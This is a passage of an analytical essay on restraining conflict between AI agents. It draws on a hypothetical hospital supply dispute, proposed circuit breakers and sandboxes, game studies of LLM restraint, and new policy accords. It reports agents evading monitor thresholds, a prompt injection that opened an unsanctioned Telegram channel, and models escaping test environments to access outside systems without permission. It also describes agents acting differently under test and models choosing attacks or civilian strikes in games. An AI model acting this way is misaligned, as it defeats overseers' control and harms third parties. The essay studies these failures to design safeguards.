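The promise not to attack has lasted better than the promise to be neutral. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Statement on the risks of escalating offensive cyber postures* still rules out offensive operations by companies. But it leaves room for limited technical help when a government lawfully disrupts an attacker, and that government may be a belligerent. The exception could matter more because many states are adding offensive cyber forces, according to the Accord's *Year 8 Report*.

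### When the shared service becomes a target

A provider can suffer because of what an enemy thinks its customers are doing. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Soon afterward, a strike that may have been aimed at something nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the resulting outages affected banking and payments.

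Iranian state television linked the attacks to the data centers' supposed support for enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security found no public evidence that any armed force was using the centers. Under the law of armed conflict, a data center can become a lawful target if armed forces use it or plan to use it, but a provider's contract with an army is not enough.

The law is less settled when military and civilian servers share a building. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military target. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must also weigh the harm to the building's civilian parts. Putting military work in separate buildings would therefore protect other customers better than a declaration of neutrality, if the enemy could tell which buildings were military.

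### Putting barriers between agents

A marketplace can also limit what agents can do to each other. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside a "sandbox", a closed-off computing environment. A fully insulated sandbox has no link to the open internet, real financial systems or critical infrastructure. This would keep disputes inside it from hurting outsiders, but it would also prevent Fenwick from buying real pumps there.

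They therefore favor a semi-permeable sandbox with a fixed set of monitored channels, in which people approve an agent's output before it affects the real world. Every useful channel can also let harm out, which they call the leakage problem. Human approval may also fail if the agents send more requests than people can read.

Firewalls inside the market could separate purchasing from freight. Fenwick's agent would have to reach Tolland's through a gateway, which might accept a delivery form but no free text. Such a gateway would stop most hidden instructions and requests for favors, but misunderstandings would still be possible, since one company could use "deadline" to mean the day of dispatch and another the day of arrival.

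Delays separate the agents in time. Reid and colleagues suggest a mandatory wait between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. If Fenwick's and Marlow's agents respond to each other within a second, they can make 600 moves in the ten minutes it takes a manager to notice an alert. If each move takes effect only after five minutes, they can make two. Reid and colleagues also propose clearance periods, during which a principal can cancel a deal before it becomes final. Both measures would delay a hospital's urgent order, so a market would need an emergency exception that agents could not easily abuse.

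### Circuit breakers and alarms

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or halts activity when a measured sign of danger passes a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for sudden increases in trading between agents, or for one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. The first response would be local, such as raising fees or limiting how many requests an agent can send, and the last resort would be to pause all non-essential activity. Normal trading would resume once overseers had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

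If Fenwick's agent went from 10 requests a minute to 2,000, the breaker might first slow that agent and then pause the market for pumps. Neither Tolland nor the wholesaler can see the whole dispute, so Reid and colleagues would pool data from all participants to spot wider patterns, such as many buyers switching sellers at once.

Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact thresholds, because an advanced agent could otherwise stay just below them. But unspoken limits worked in Korea because each side could recognize where to stop. A market could get around this conflict by publishing its rules of conduct and hiding only the thresholds for its alarms. Even then, an honest agent could trip an alarm on a busy day with no way to foresee it.

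| Measure | What triggers it | Who can act | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-permeable sandbox | Any message or payment that would leave the market | Market operator and human reviewers | Proposed, with prototypes still needed |
| Firewall between markets | A request from one market to another | Market operator | Proposed |
| Transaction delay | Any transaction the rule covers | Market operator | Proposed for agent markets |
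| Clearance period | A deal between two agents | Either principal, before the deal is final | Proposed for agent markets |
| Population-level monitoring | Runs all the time and flags unusual patterns | Market operator, using participants' data | Proposed, with no system in place for the open internet |
| Limits on a single agent | Too many actions or too much spending | The agent's own principal | Feasible now, but safe limits are hard to choose |
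| Market-wide circuit breaker | A danger sign above its threshold | Automatic system, then human overseers | Stock exchanges use them, but agent versions are at an early stage |

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. Stock exchanges offer a useful but limited precedent. An exchange controls its own trading system and can close it, but a conflict among agents could pass through several marketplaces, tool libraries and identity services. According to Reid and colleagues, no single operator could halt such a conflict, no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that stopped everyone's business.

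### Copies, speed and inspection

States decide separately whether to join a war, but many agents may be copies of one system. Suppose 100 bystander agents each have a 1% chance of joining a dispute. If their choices are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one joins, but less than a one-in-a-million chance that ten or more do. If all 100 respond identically, there is a 99% chance that none joins and a 1% chance that all do. The average number that join is one in both cases, but only identical agents pose a serious risk of turning a small dispute into a very large one. Using agents built on different models would reduce that risk.

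Copying also makes it harder to stop an agent. If Fenwick's agent has passed tasks to others, pausing the original leaves those tasks running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that the system track all delegated work so that overseers can stop that work too.

Agents have no fixed territory, so a barrier between them covers only the channels its designers thought of. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a Telegram connection to an attacker. The agent then took messages through it, outside the system that was supposed to govern the agent. Similarly, when Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, it also crossed borders that the zone in eastern Ukraine did not cover.

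The Concert of Europe could spend weeks consulting, but AI agents could do a great deal of damage before their principals had time to confer. People would have to agree on most firebreaks in advance and let software apply them. Software can respond as fast as the agents, but it can also halt a market over a false alarm. A pause can also favor one side. For example, if Fenwick's agent has already secured the pumps, freezing everything leaves Fenwick in control of them.

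Agents' clearest advantage over governments is that they can be inspected. Britain could not examine the German chancellor's thinking in 1914, but an overseer can read an agent's instructions, permissions and messages, and run it in a test market. But an agent's written explanation may not match what produced its behavior, and the agent may behave differently in a test. Tests can reveal an agent's ability to sabotage a rival but can't rule it out. Fenwick and Marlow would also probably refuse to show each other their agents' instructions, so they would need an inspector they both trusted.

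### Who controls the barrier

A gateway has no population to suffer from being caught between two sides, no factions that could invite one side in, and no ambitions. In these respects it is a better buffer than Laos or Poland could have been. But the company that runs it has interests. It may earn more from Fenwick than from Marlow, or sell pumps itself.

Someone could also seize the gateway. In the buffer model, a buffer is safe only if capturing it weakens the captor, but capturing a gateway would strengthen the captor, who could read both sides' messages and cut either side off. Tomašev and colleagues likewise warn that whoever captured a market's controls could disable them or use them as a weapon.

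They recommend several independent overseers with the power to investigate and intervene. The marketplace would still have to decide how many must agree to order a halt. If one is enough, Fenwick needs to win over only one overseer to shut down Marlow's trade. If they must all agree, one friendly overseer can keep the market open while Fenwick's agent carries on.

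## Limits and agreements among AI agents and their principals

Gateways and circuit breakers restrain agents from outside. Agents might also restrain themselves if each expects the others to, or their principals might agree on limits for them.

### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested whether language models refrain from attacking each other in a simple game. In each round, every agent chooses to attack or do nothing, and the game ends after any round with an attack. An agent does best if it attacks while the other does nothing, next best if neither attacks, worse if both attack, and worst if it does nothing while the other attacks.

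In the basic version, two agents play without exchanging messages, and they do not know that the game stops after ten rounds. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents that the game lasts ten rounds, or letting them post public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times against copies of itself, for 320 games in all. The table gives the share of games that ended in an attack.

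| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The basic game comes closest to testing tacit limits, because the agents could not talk. Nobody attacked in 28 of its 80 games, and Sonnet played 20 of those 28. Agents can therefore show restraint without communicating, but whether they do depends heavily on the model.

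The agents also had an easier task than Schelling's players. They had only two options, one of which was "do nothing", while Schelling's players had to pick the same line on a map full of possible lines. Copies of one model probably also find it easier to settle on the same option, since whatever stands out to one is likely to stand out to the other. The games never paired Sonnet with GPT-5. If they had, Sonnet would probably have held back in the first round and suffered the worst outcome.

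An agent can also see a conspicuous moment as the time to attack. In the three-agent version, a Sonnet agent that had kept the peace until round ten called that round a "natural focal point" for everyone to attack together.

Adding a third agent raises the chance of an attack partly because one more player could start it. But individual agents also became more aggressive, with about 62% attacking, compared with 49% in the basic game. These games cannot show whether a fight between two agents would stay between two, because any attack ended the game for everyone and gave the worst outcome to every agent that had done nothing.

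Telling the agents when the game would end eliminated cooperation. In the tenth and last round, an agent has no future peace to protect, so it has every reason to attack. If both agents expect that, they have no reason to hold back in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Several agents wrote out this argument before attacking, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first round. A truce between agents could be weak from the start for the same reason if its end date is published. Principals could let the truce run until one of them gives notice, although the notice period would also have a known end.

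### What the messages did

In the version with messages, the agents posted to a public log that both could read from the next round onward. Some used it to propose rules. One GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". Another proposed that either side give one round's notice if it wanted to stop cooperating, so that both could attack together. If both agents honored such a rule, neither would gain by attacking, because an announced attack leaves both worse off than peace. But an agent that wants to attack does better by keeping quiet, so the rule works only between agents that already trust each other.

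The other models made simpler appeals. GPT-5 Mini repeatedly pledged to do nothing and asked the other agent to do the same. Sonnet wrote about partnership and counted the peaceful rounds, while Gemini argued that both sides would gain from continuing.

Writing more elaborate rules did not make the games more peaceful. GPT-5 proposed procedures in about 29% of its messages, and the other models almost never did, yet 90% of GPT-5's games ended in an attack. GPT-5 argued openly for attacking in nearly half of its messages.

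Chupilkin concludes that communication reduced conflict by letting agents signal and reciprocate, but the timing of the attacks suggests that most of the benefit came from agents knowing they would be able to talk, which made them less likely to attack at once. Of the 34 attacks in the version with messages, 33 came in round one, before either agent had read a message from the other. Among the games that continued past round one, only one of the 47 with messages and one of the 29 without them ended in an attack.

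The channel also did little to protect an agent from a determined attacker. Games in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7, but games in which only one attacked rose from 25 to 27.

### A written rule in a simulated war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested models on a limit that states have already put in writing, the ban on attacking civilians. In each simulation, a single model controlled six invented nations through 14 turns of an air war. Each turn, every nation chose three of 30 possible actions, which ranged from diplomacy to strikes on military bases, hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1.

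Depending on the model, at least one nation struck a civilian site in 16.7% to 66.7% of runs. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90, but only the gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is statistically clear.

Even LLaMA-3.1, which had the highest of these averages, chose a civilian target in only about 1.4% of 252 choices (six nations choosing three actions on each of 14 turns). But a single breach may end a limit between enemies, and an agent that respects the limit in 98 choices out of 100 will still break it in most long wars.

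The agents' choices also grew harsher. Drinkall estimated that strikes on civilian sites, or on sites with both civilian and military uses, caused an average of 16.5 civilian deaths each in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. The estimate for each strike is rough because it rests on only three past attacks.

The ban on attacking civilians is written down, which makes it much clearer than most tacit limits. Models still crossed it, which is a bad sign for limits that agents would have to work out for themselves.

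### From games to deployed agents

Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, and none of the simulated agents had real tools, customers or money. A model playing a game may treat an attack as an ordinary move, as a chess player would, whereas a hospital's purchasing agent has detailed instructions and works for an organization that others can sue. Chupilkin also warns against taking the agents' stated reasons at face value.

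Simulations can still show that a particular failure is possible and help compare conditions, such as having two agents rather than three. But Fenwick cannot use them to estimate how often its own agent will break a limit.

Incidents involving real systems show more directly that a model can cross a boundary its developer meant it to respect and affect an outsider, though these incidents were not fights between agents. By late September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which their models also got out of test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

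### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI.

Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring its models during training and deployment, having an internal team check that the monitoring works, hiring an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and setting up an independent board committee to receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

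The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start".

The accord does not cover conflict between agents. The nearest clause, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026), is a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This would apply if a company's model attacked a rival's system by accident. It would much less clearly apply to an attack ordered by the model's user, since that attack would be intended. The signatories also made no promise about what to do if two of their models clash, or about keeping other agents out of the dispute.

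### Britain's proposed compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Governments have not agreed on a text. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
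- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that these should start a conversation about global guardrails, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

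The proposal does not cover conflict between agents either. Under the first guardrail, AI should do what people want, but rival governments want different things. Two agents could each obey their own government perfectly and still fight. Letting people step in would help only if both governments chose to do so. Quick incident reports may be more useful, because a government that knows another country's agent has malfunctioned is less likely to mistake the damage for an attack.

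### How they compare with the Concert

| | Concert of Europe | White House accord | Manchester Compact, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Five great powers | Six American companies and the president | Potentially the whole G20 |
| Regular consultation | Mostly when a crisis arose | Regular meetings about standards | Talks through the G20 |
| Restraint of one's own side | Expected, with pressure from the other members | The main purpose, but each company arranges its own checks | Human control and independent checks |
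| Shared interest in avoiding a general conflict | Strong after the Napoleonic Wars, weaker after 1848 | A shared interest in avoiding accidents, among competitors | A shared fear of losing control, among states that include rivals |
| Covers conflict between agents | Does not apply | No | No |

The accord is strongest where it commits each company to restraining its own side. But each company's own board oversees its checks, whereas a member of the Concert had to answer to the other powers. Nothing in the published terms lets Google, for example, question Meta's controls.

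The six companies in the accord can meet easily, partly because it leaves out so many others. No developers from outside the United States signed it, nor did the firms and governments that use agents. If an American company's agent clashed with a Chinese company's, only one side would have signed. The G20 includes both countries' governments, but it has 21 members, counting the European Union and the African Union, which makes 210 pairs of members. A smaller group of governments with the most advanced developers might be easier to start with.

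The shared interest is also weaker than it was in 1815, after two decades of war with France. The incidents that preceded the accord were far less severe, though Basu calls them the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, and Burnham said some people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed. A company that would lose from a widespread conflict among agents might still gain from a small one that hurt only a competitor.

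### When agents break their principals' agreement

Even a good agreement between principals depends on how their agents interpret it. Suppose Fenwick and Marlow settle their quarrel over the infusion pumps and agree that neither agent will "interfere" with the other's orders. Each hospital group adds this to its own agent's instructions. Fenwick's agent then offers the wholesaler a bonus to ship Fenwick's pumps first, which delays Marlow's. Fenwick considers this normal bargaining, but Marlow's agent classes it as interference and starts posting bad reviews again, even though neither principal has broken its word.

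A more precise rule would help. If the agreement barred each agent from contacting a supplier about the other's order, it would clearly allow the bonus, and Marlow's agent would not be in breach.

An agent can also break a rule it has been given correctly. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham in which the AI Security Institute wrote that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Even rare failures add up when agents take many actions. If Fenwick's group of agents and Marlow's group each take 1,000 actions a day in total, and break the agreement once in 10,000 actions, there will be a breach about every five days on average.

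How much damage follows depends on the response. Let *r* be the chance that a breach provokes retaliation, and suppose that each act of retaliation counts as another breach. One mistake then leads to an average of

1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

hostile acts, including the first. If *r* is 0.5, the average is two. If *r* is 0.9, it is ten, and if *r* is 1, the exchange continues until someone stops it.

The principals can lower *r* in advance by telling their agents to stop and report a breach instead of retaliating.

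An agent that never responds would be easy to exploit, so it needs a way to protect itself. The Hague rules solved a similar problem for neutral states by not treating resistance to violations of their neutrality as a hostile act. The hospital groups could likewise let their agents block messages and refuse requests, but require a person to approve anything that would harm the other side.

A principal could also order an attack and blame it on a malfunction. Because developers cannot guarantee how their models behave, this excuse will often sound plausible. Marlow may want to accept it to avoid a bigger fight, but an agreement will not last if either side can break it and blame the software. In 1950 the United States punished the pilots who had strafed a Soviet airfield by mistake. Fenwick could make its own excuse more believable by withdrawing the agent, paying for the damage and letting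 an inspector see the agent's instructions.

### Who should see the log

A shared log of the agents' instructions and actions could help Marlow decide whether to believe Fenwick. If the log shows that no manager ordered the attack, Marlow has less reason to retaliate.

In the games with public messages, some agents cited the log's record of peaceful rounds as a reason to continue. But any attack ended those games immediately, so there were no hidden violations for a log to expose.

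Secrecy about the Soviet pilots helped to limit the war in Korea, even though American officials knew about them. If only the two principals could read a log, they could likewise overlook a breach, as Washington did. They would face pressure to respond if customers, shareholders or voters could read it too. Even a private log could become public through a leak or a lawsuit.

If Marlow's agent checks the log every second and has orders to answer every breach, nobody at Marlow gets the chance to decide against responding to one. Marlow would have to decide beforehand which breaches its agent should ignore and which it should refer to a person.

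If logs are private, companies could hide a pattern of dangerous behavior. Burnham wants governments and the public to know about the risks. At the same hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. One compromise would be to show every breach immediately to the other principal and an independent inspector, and to publish a summary some weeks later. The principals would have to immediately disclose anything that harmed outsiders, so that those people could protect themselves.

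Openness between companies probably does more good than harm, because a company that discovers a breach can go to court instead of striking back. Two hostile governments may not have that option, so a delay before publication could give them time to settle a small breach quietly.
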